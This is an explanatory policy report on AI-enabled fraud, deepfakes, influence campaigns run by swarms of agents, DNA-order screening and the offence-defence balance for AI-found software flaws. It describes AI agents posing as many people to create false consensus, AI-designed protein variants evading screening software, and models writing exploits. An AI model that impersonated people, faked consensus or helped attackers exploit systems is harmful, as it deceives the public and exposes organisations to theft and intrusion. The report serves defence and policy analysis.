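AI-made video has become similarly hard to detect. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), people recognised 52.6% of AI-made videos and 76.0% of real ones. The best automatic detector ranked a fake video as more suspicious than a real one 69.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so a fake might be easier to spot in a long video call. People can still do well in some conditions. In *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, they scored 0.784 on phone-quality videos, while automatic detectors scored 0.537, close to guessing.

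Training listeners may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief practice changed their brain responses but did not make them better at telling fake voices from real ones.

The recipient of an email needs to know whether the request in it is genuine. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not establish that, because honest people also use AI to write emails, and a fraudster can send a false invoice from a supplier's real account.

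### Checks that do not depend on the message

An employee can check a request by ending the call or leaving the email unanswered, then calling the supposed sender to confirm it, using a number recorded before the request arrived. A perfect voice clone does not help an attacker who cannot answer that phone. According to the FBI, home buyers sent more than $449,000 in August 2025 to a fraudster who had posed as their lawyers by email. A call to the lawyers' office, using a number from earlier paperwork, would probably have exposed the fraud.

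Calling back fails if the number comes from the suspicious message or if the attacker has taken over the phone line. It also doesn't help the victim of a romance scam, who may have only ever known the scammer. This limit is serious because investment fraud cost $8.6 billion in 2025, compared with $3.0 billion for business email compromise, the fraud that calling back suits best.

A payment delay gives people time to discover the fraud. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate. Speed also matters after the money leaves. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. The rate for all fraud is probably much lower, because these were cases that victims had reported and the FBI had chosen to pursue.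 Cryptocurrency, which was involved in $7.2 billion of the investment losses, is harder to recover because there is usually no bank to reverse the transfer.

A delay also achieves little if the victim trusts the scammer throughout. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them. It reached 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, an average of about $60,000 each.

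Requiring two people to approve a payment helps most when they check it separately. Suppose each would approve a false invoice 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it 1% of the time. If the second person trusts the first, the rate stays near 10%, so the second person should call the supplier themselves.

Phishing-resistant login keys protect against fake websites, but they cannot stop people from logging in to their real bank and sending money to a criminal. EU payment rules require banks to tie the approval code for an online payment to its amount and recipient, so changing either one afterwards invalidates the code. But the code offers no protection when a criminal has persuaded the customer to approve the criminal's account as the recipient.

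The strength of each check depends on who or what enforces it. If a company's rules require a call-back but its payment system does not, a convincing message that appears to come from the chief executive can persuade an employee to skip the call. If the system blocks the payment until a second person approves it, the attacker has to deceive that person as well.

### Influence campaigns run by many agents

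An influence campaign can succeed without anyone logging in or paying. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; journal version in *Science*, January 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that pose as many different people and adapt to how others respond. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the main danger as "synthetic consensus", the illusion that many people agree, which can shift opinions and norms.

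People targeted by an influence campaign can do little except doubt the messages. The company that carries the messages can do more because it controls the accounts. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the audio cost $150 to make and that the phone company that transmitted the calls was fined $1 million.

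A social media platform can look for coordination by comparing what accounts do. It records the links each account shares and the posts it promotes, and gives more weight to rare choices, since millions of people may share a popular news story. It then looks for groups of accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. If an account had an independent 1% chance of sharing each of five obscure links, the chance of it sharing all five would be one in ten billion. But real people's choices are not independent, because members of a campaign group or fan club share the same links. The platform therefore has to compare suspicious accounts with genuine communities, or it will punish ordinary activists.

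Older bot networks were often detectable because they repeated the same text, but AI agents can word every post differently. The agents must still support the same claim to create an appearance of agreement, so the Max Planck Society recommends looking for statistically unlikely consensus. An operator could make the accounts behave less alike, but this would probably weaken the appearance of agreement.

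Evidence that such campaigns change minds is much weaker than evidence that they are possible. The *Science* article is a policy argument, and Schroeder and colleagues write that the swarms' "ultimate impact is not predetermined". Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election and found no meaningful relationship between seeing its posts and changes in attitudes or voting. This is a reason not to assume that large campaigns are effective, although people rather than AI ran that one, and the study would not have detected a slow change in what a whole community considers normal.

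### Limiting accounts and proving that each has a person behind it

Limits on how much each account can post do little if an operator can open 10,000 accounts. Platforms can make accounts more expensive by asking for a phone number, a fee or an identity document. Gressel and colleagues report that romance scammers often set up profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100. At that price, 10,000 accounts would cost $700,000 to $1 million, which would deter a lone activist but not a state.

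A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a distinct person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks someone once and signs a secret number stored on that person's phone. To open an account, the phone combines the secret with the platform's name:

tag = f(secret, platform)

The function f always gives the same tag for the same secret and platform, but nobody can recover the secret from the tag. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that the tag comes from a secret the issuer signed, without revealing which secret. The platform rejects a second account with the same tag. Each platform receives a different tag for the same secret, so platforms cannot match their users by comparing tags.

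This would be a hard barrier against one person opening many accounts, as long as the issuer is honest and the cryptography is secure. It would not show that the account holder wrote the posts. An operator could rent credentials from real people and have agents run their accounts, and a hostile government that issued credentials could issue them to people who don't exist.

Credentials create privacy risks because the issuer needs identity documents or biometric data and may keep a list of everyone who holds a credential. A leak could expose that list, and people whose biometric data leaked could not replace their irises or fingerprints. People without documents might be shut out of online discussion, and a dissident could no longer keep a second, anonymous account on the same platform. A milder option is to let anyone post but count only verified accounts when deciding which topics are popular.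 This would reduce the reward for fake engagement and still allow anonymous speech.

### Screening orders for DNA

AI can offer biological advice or design a protein, but harming anyone with a biological agent requires physical material. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into something physical. Suppliers can compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous, have an expert examine any match, and check who the customer is. These checks don't depend on which AI the customer used or whether it had guardrails.

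*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software could catch AI-designed proteins. The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and the software did not consistently catch them, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports. They then worked with the industry to update the software. GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. It adds that the variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality.

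The remaining 3% is a reason to check customers as well as sequences, because a customer check can stop an order even when the software does not recognise the sequence. Suppliers can also update their software as soon as researchers find a gap, without waiting for millions of users to install a fix.

The law has only begun to require this. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, describes a US policy of 5 November 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers who verify customers and screen orders. This practice was previously voluntary. The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, until October 2027.

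The new U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover privately funded buyers or other countries, and it only encourages manufacturers to take back machines already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for making the policy work, has not received enough money to do so. Drew Endy of Stanford University still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can extend the requirement to everyone else and that the legal text already exists.

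Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market, and points to parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural outbreak.

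### Where the hard barriers are

| Target | What can be a hard barrier | What is only friction |
|---|---|---|
| Computer network | A missing key or permission | Hidden addresses, tedious steps |
| Payments | A system that will not pay without separate approval | Training, warnings, spotting fakes |
| Public opinion | One account per credential, which limits numbers but not persuasion | Account fees, posting limits, coordination detection |
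| Biological materials | A supplier's refusal to ship without checking the customer and order | Refusals by AI models |

Running many agents at once helps an attacker more in targeting people than in obtaining or using biological materials. A fraudster can approach thousands of people in parallel, and an influence campaign relies partly on how many people appear to be involved. With biological materials, a supplier still has to approve each order and someone still has to do the laboratory work.

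The defences also differ in how much time defenders have to act. A bank can sometimes recover a payment hours after the victim sends it, and a platform can delete fake accounts, though it can't undo the impression they have already made. A supplier has to finish its checks before it ships the material.

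## Does cheap attacking AI favour attackers or defenders over time?

Cheap attacking AI will probably favour attackers at first. It may later favour defenders, but only in software whose users install fixes quickly. On equipment that never receives fixes, attackers are likely to keep gaining an advantage. Nobody has measured the overall balance, and the events of 2026 offer support for both optimistic and pessimistic views.

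### The case for each side

A defender has to guard every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. The attacker also chooses when to strike, as exploit_agent's makers did when they attacked websites that had not yet installed a published fix. An attacker loses little when an attempt fails, and cheap agents reduce that loss further.

The first of these advantages weakens once the attacker is inside, because an intruder usually has to take several more steps without setting off an alarm, and the defender needs to notice only one of them, as long as someone responds in time. If there are five steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each, the intruder gets through unnoticed about 33% of the time.

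Software makers have advantages of their own. They can search the source code, which an attacker often has to reconstruct from the compiled program. They can also test a program before anyone uses it. A single fix then protects everyone who installs it. Similarly, The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's Clem Delangue thinks defensive AI systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. But attackers can reuse an exploit just as widely, so much depends on whether the fix or the exploit reaches users first.

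### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this balance can change as both sides spend more. Earlier writers often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needed $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, $6 million would overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. Half a wall achieves little because the attacker can go round it, so doubling the budget to complete the wall more than doubles the protection.

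They apply this idea to zero-days with a simple model. A system has N flaws, the attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender puts in enough to find D. A flaw becomes a zero-day if only the attacker finds it:

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days, and if each finds five, 2.5. If each finds eight, the number falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Later the defender has found nearly everything, so little is left to exploit. AI that makes searching cheaper for both sides has the same effect as more effort from both.

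Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- An attack on a fully defended point achieves almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find points that the defender has covered poorly.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but success at even one point does real harm.

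They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. A ship cannot surround itself with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If both sides keep adding missiles, more of the attacker's missiles get through.

### Which of the assumptions fit AI agents?

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers would rarely find the same flaws as defenders, so defenders gained little by searching. AI probably increases the overlap, since GLM-5.3 found the same unreported Firefox flaw in every attempt. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more overlap favours the defender. If each side finds five of ten flaws, the attacker has an average of 2.5 zero-days when the discoveries are unrelated, but none when both sides find the same five. However, the defender has to find them first, which Mozilla had not done with the Firefox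 flaw.

Software makers keep releasing new code, and AI helps them write it faster, so the assumption that nobody adds new flaws is unrealistic. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear.

The model also assumes that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, but Ament and colleagues spent about as much on attacking Chrome as on Firefox and got no working attack on Chrome. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern, though diminishing returns would probably make the later stage more expensive for defenders to reach.

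A more serious problem is that a flaw counts as harmless once the defender has found it, which is true only after users install the fix. The model can be extended to allow for this. Let r be the share of fixes that users install in time, and suppose that attackers learn from every published fix. If neither A nor D exceeds N, then:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N + (1 − r) × D

The second term adds the flaws that have a published fix but remain on users' machines. The table shows the result for ten flaws.

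| Flaws found by each side | All fixes installed | Half installed | None installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 10 |

These figures are illustrative, and they are pessimistic because attackers exploit only a tiny share of published flaws. But they show how the same research can help one user and harm another. If the attacker finds five flaws and the defender does not search, the attacker can use five flaws against a router that never receives updates. If the defender then finds five and publishes the fixes, the attacker can use 7.5 against that router.

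The number of flaws is also a poor measure of harm. An attacker with one good exploit may do as much damage as one with ten, so the defender may gain little until almost every flaw is fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to future work. It may not fit their model, because people do not have a fixed list of weaknesses that a defender could find and repair.

### Buying time with restrictions

If attackers benefit first, defenders have reason to delay the spread of attacking AI while they prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which lasts from when a dangerous ability appears in the leading models until it becomes widely available.

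Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping such AI from malicious people by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. She sees a possible role for each measure but does not think they can work indefinitely. Training the best model costs more each year, so few companies can do it and a government could keep track of them. But the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls have been enormously costly and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

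Restrictions can still lengthen the buffer, as can forecasting dangerous abilities. Toner suggests using the time to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, build new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery from major attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society should adapt to advanced AI as well as restrict what it can do.

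Toner warns that the buffer may be too short or the repairs too difficult. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to this, because it was made by further training GLM-5.2, which was already public.

The buffer for Mythos Preview's exploit-writing skill lasted less than five months, from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August. In that time, a program that updates every week had about 20 chances to receive fixes, while a hospital scanner that its maker services once a year may have had none.

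In July, Epoch AI judged that the strongest models had so far mainly helped defenders, probably because access to them was restricted. It based this on the large increase in serious flaws that people were disclosing and fixing. But it expected many more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if the ability spread.

Governments did not use all of this time well. In June, Axios (2026) reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The same week, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the Five Eyes warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could keep these abilities from malicious users.

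### Would an open-weight Mythos have been manageable?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the effects "could be severe" if such abilities spread. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", with attackers gaining zero-day exploits for almost all software. Lambert later collected these statements as examples of the debate and considered Mowshowitz's the more reasonable.

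Lambert first replied the same month in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, pointing out that people had raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected open-weight models to take 6 to 18 months to reproduce an ability from a closed one. He guessed that running a model like Mythos would take around 100 data-centre chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which would keep it from most attackers. However, he was unsure how much special expertise had gone into Mythos and how bad the state of the world's software was.

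His estimates were too optimistic about exploit writing. GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview within five months, and probably needs only about eight chips. His estimates were closer for hacking in general, since Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

In July, Lambert argued in Interconnects that nobody had yet shown hosted models to be safer than open ones. He noted that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos even during its most limited release.

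On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model by accident, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing risk rather than a sudden jump. According to Blanco, Lambert also said that closed models were behind most publicly documented attacks, and that the true answer would take years to know.

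After the "Black October" disclosures, Lambert wrote on 30 October that he still largely stood by his view but was "nervous" about it. He accepted that he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and that some people in AI safety deserved more credit for describing a new period of instability. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert did not treat this as strong evidence, because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of large thefts.

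The two sides now disagree less than their language in April suggested. Lambert expects expensive, difficult work for the software industry, close to what Mowshowitz predicted. Nothing publicly known by the end of October amounted to the disaster Wiblin feared, but two months of open-weight access is a short test.

The April warnings were about attackers getting Mythos before defenders had prepared. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had already spent months working with Mythos Preview, so its release did not test that original claim. The absence of a disaster could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay worked. Comparing software that Anthropic's partners had checked with similar software they had not would help distinguish these explanations. If attackers did much more damage through the unchecked software, the delay probably mattered.

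Commercial interests affect this debate. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, according to a July article in Lawfare. A ban would remove cheaper competitors to those companies. Lambert argues that a national ban would only move the development of open models to other countries.

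### Who becomes safer and who does not

A large software company can run the best models on its code before release and send fixes to its users automatically. A small organisation usually has to wait for its suppliers to issue a fix and then find someone to install it. *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Akshay Joshi, the World Economic Forum's head of cybersecurity. Joshi sees a widening gap in resilience between large and small organisations, and between regions, and discusses how skills shortages contribute to it.

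Cheap agents also make small organisations more worthwhile to attack. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $20,000, for an expected return of $1,000. A criminal who has to pay a specialist $5,000 for the work will leave the firm alone. If an agent can do it for $50, the attack becomes profitable.

Total losses can therefore fall while most organisations become less safe. For example, 100 large companies might each expect to lose $10 million a year, and 900 small ones $4,000 each. If AI halves the large companies' losses and doubles the small companies' losses, the total falls from about $1,004 million to $507 million, but nine in ten organisations are worse off.

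An organisation's size is only a rough guide to whether it benefits. A small shop that keeps its email and accounts with a large cloud provider gets the provider's fixes automatically, while a large hospital with old scanners doesn't get fixes for them that way.

Financial markets may widen the gap. The credit rating agency Moody's expects weak cybersecurity to raise borrowing costs as AI speeds up attacks, according to TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's* (2026). Higher borrowing costs give companies a reason to improve their security, but leave the weakest with less money to do it. Insurance does not fully make up for this. *Cyber insurance gaps widen as attacks outpace protections* (Livingston, 2026) reports that businesses remain financially exposed even as premiums rise.

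### What would settle the question

Published flaws and alerts are the easiest things to count, but the counts can be misleading. The number of published flaws rises when defenders search harder. *Falling cyber alerts may not mean lower risk at renewal* (Libatique, 2026) reports that attacks are becoming more targeted and that monitoring has blind spots, so a fall in alerts may be a bad sign.

Harm is a better measure, but it depends on more than how easy attacks are. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) used a long-run graph of deaths in conflict to argue that new technologies seldom shift the balance. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, though he found the lack of a long-run trend interesting. Losses from hacking have the same problem. If they stay level only because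 every company has doubled its security budget, attacking has become easier.

| Measurement | Sign that defenders are gaining | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year, by type of organisation | Losses fall without higher security spending | Victims may hide losses, and a few large thefts can dominate the total |
| Time to repair | Most users have the fix before a working exploit exists | An average can hide devices that never receive fixes |
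| Share of attacks contained | Defenders stop more intrusions before serious harm | Nobody counts the intrusions that defenders miss |
| Overlap between separate searches | New searches mostly find flaws that are already known | Similar models may miss the same flaws |

The overlap between searches can show roughly how many flaws remain. Suppose a software maker finds 50 flaws and an independent team finds 40, with 20 found by both. The maker has found half of the flaws the team found, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 100. The two searches together found 70, leaving about 30. If both used the same model, they would tend to find the same flaws, and the true total would be higher than this estimate.

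In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, further searching starts to help the defender once the maker has found half the flaws in its product, provided that both sides search equally hard and users install the fixes. Repeating the count with each release would show whether the maker is finding flaws faster than it adds them.
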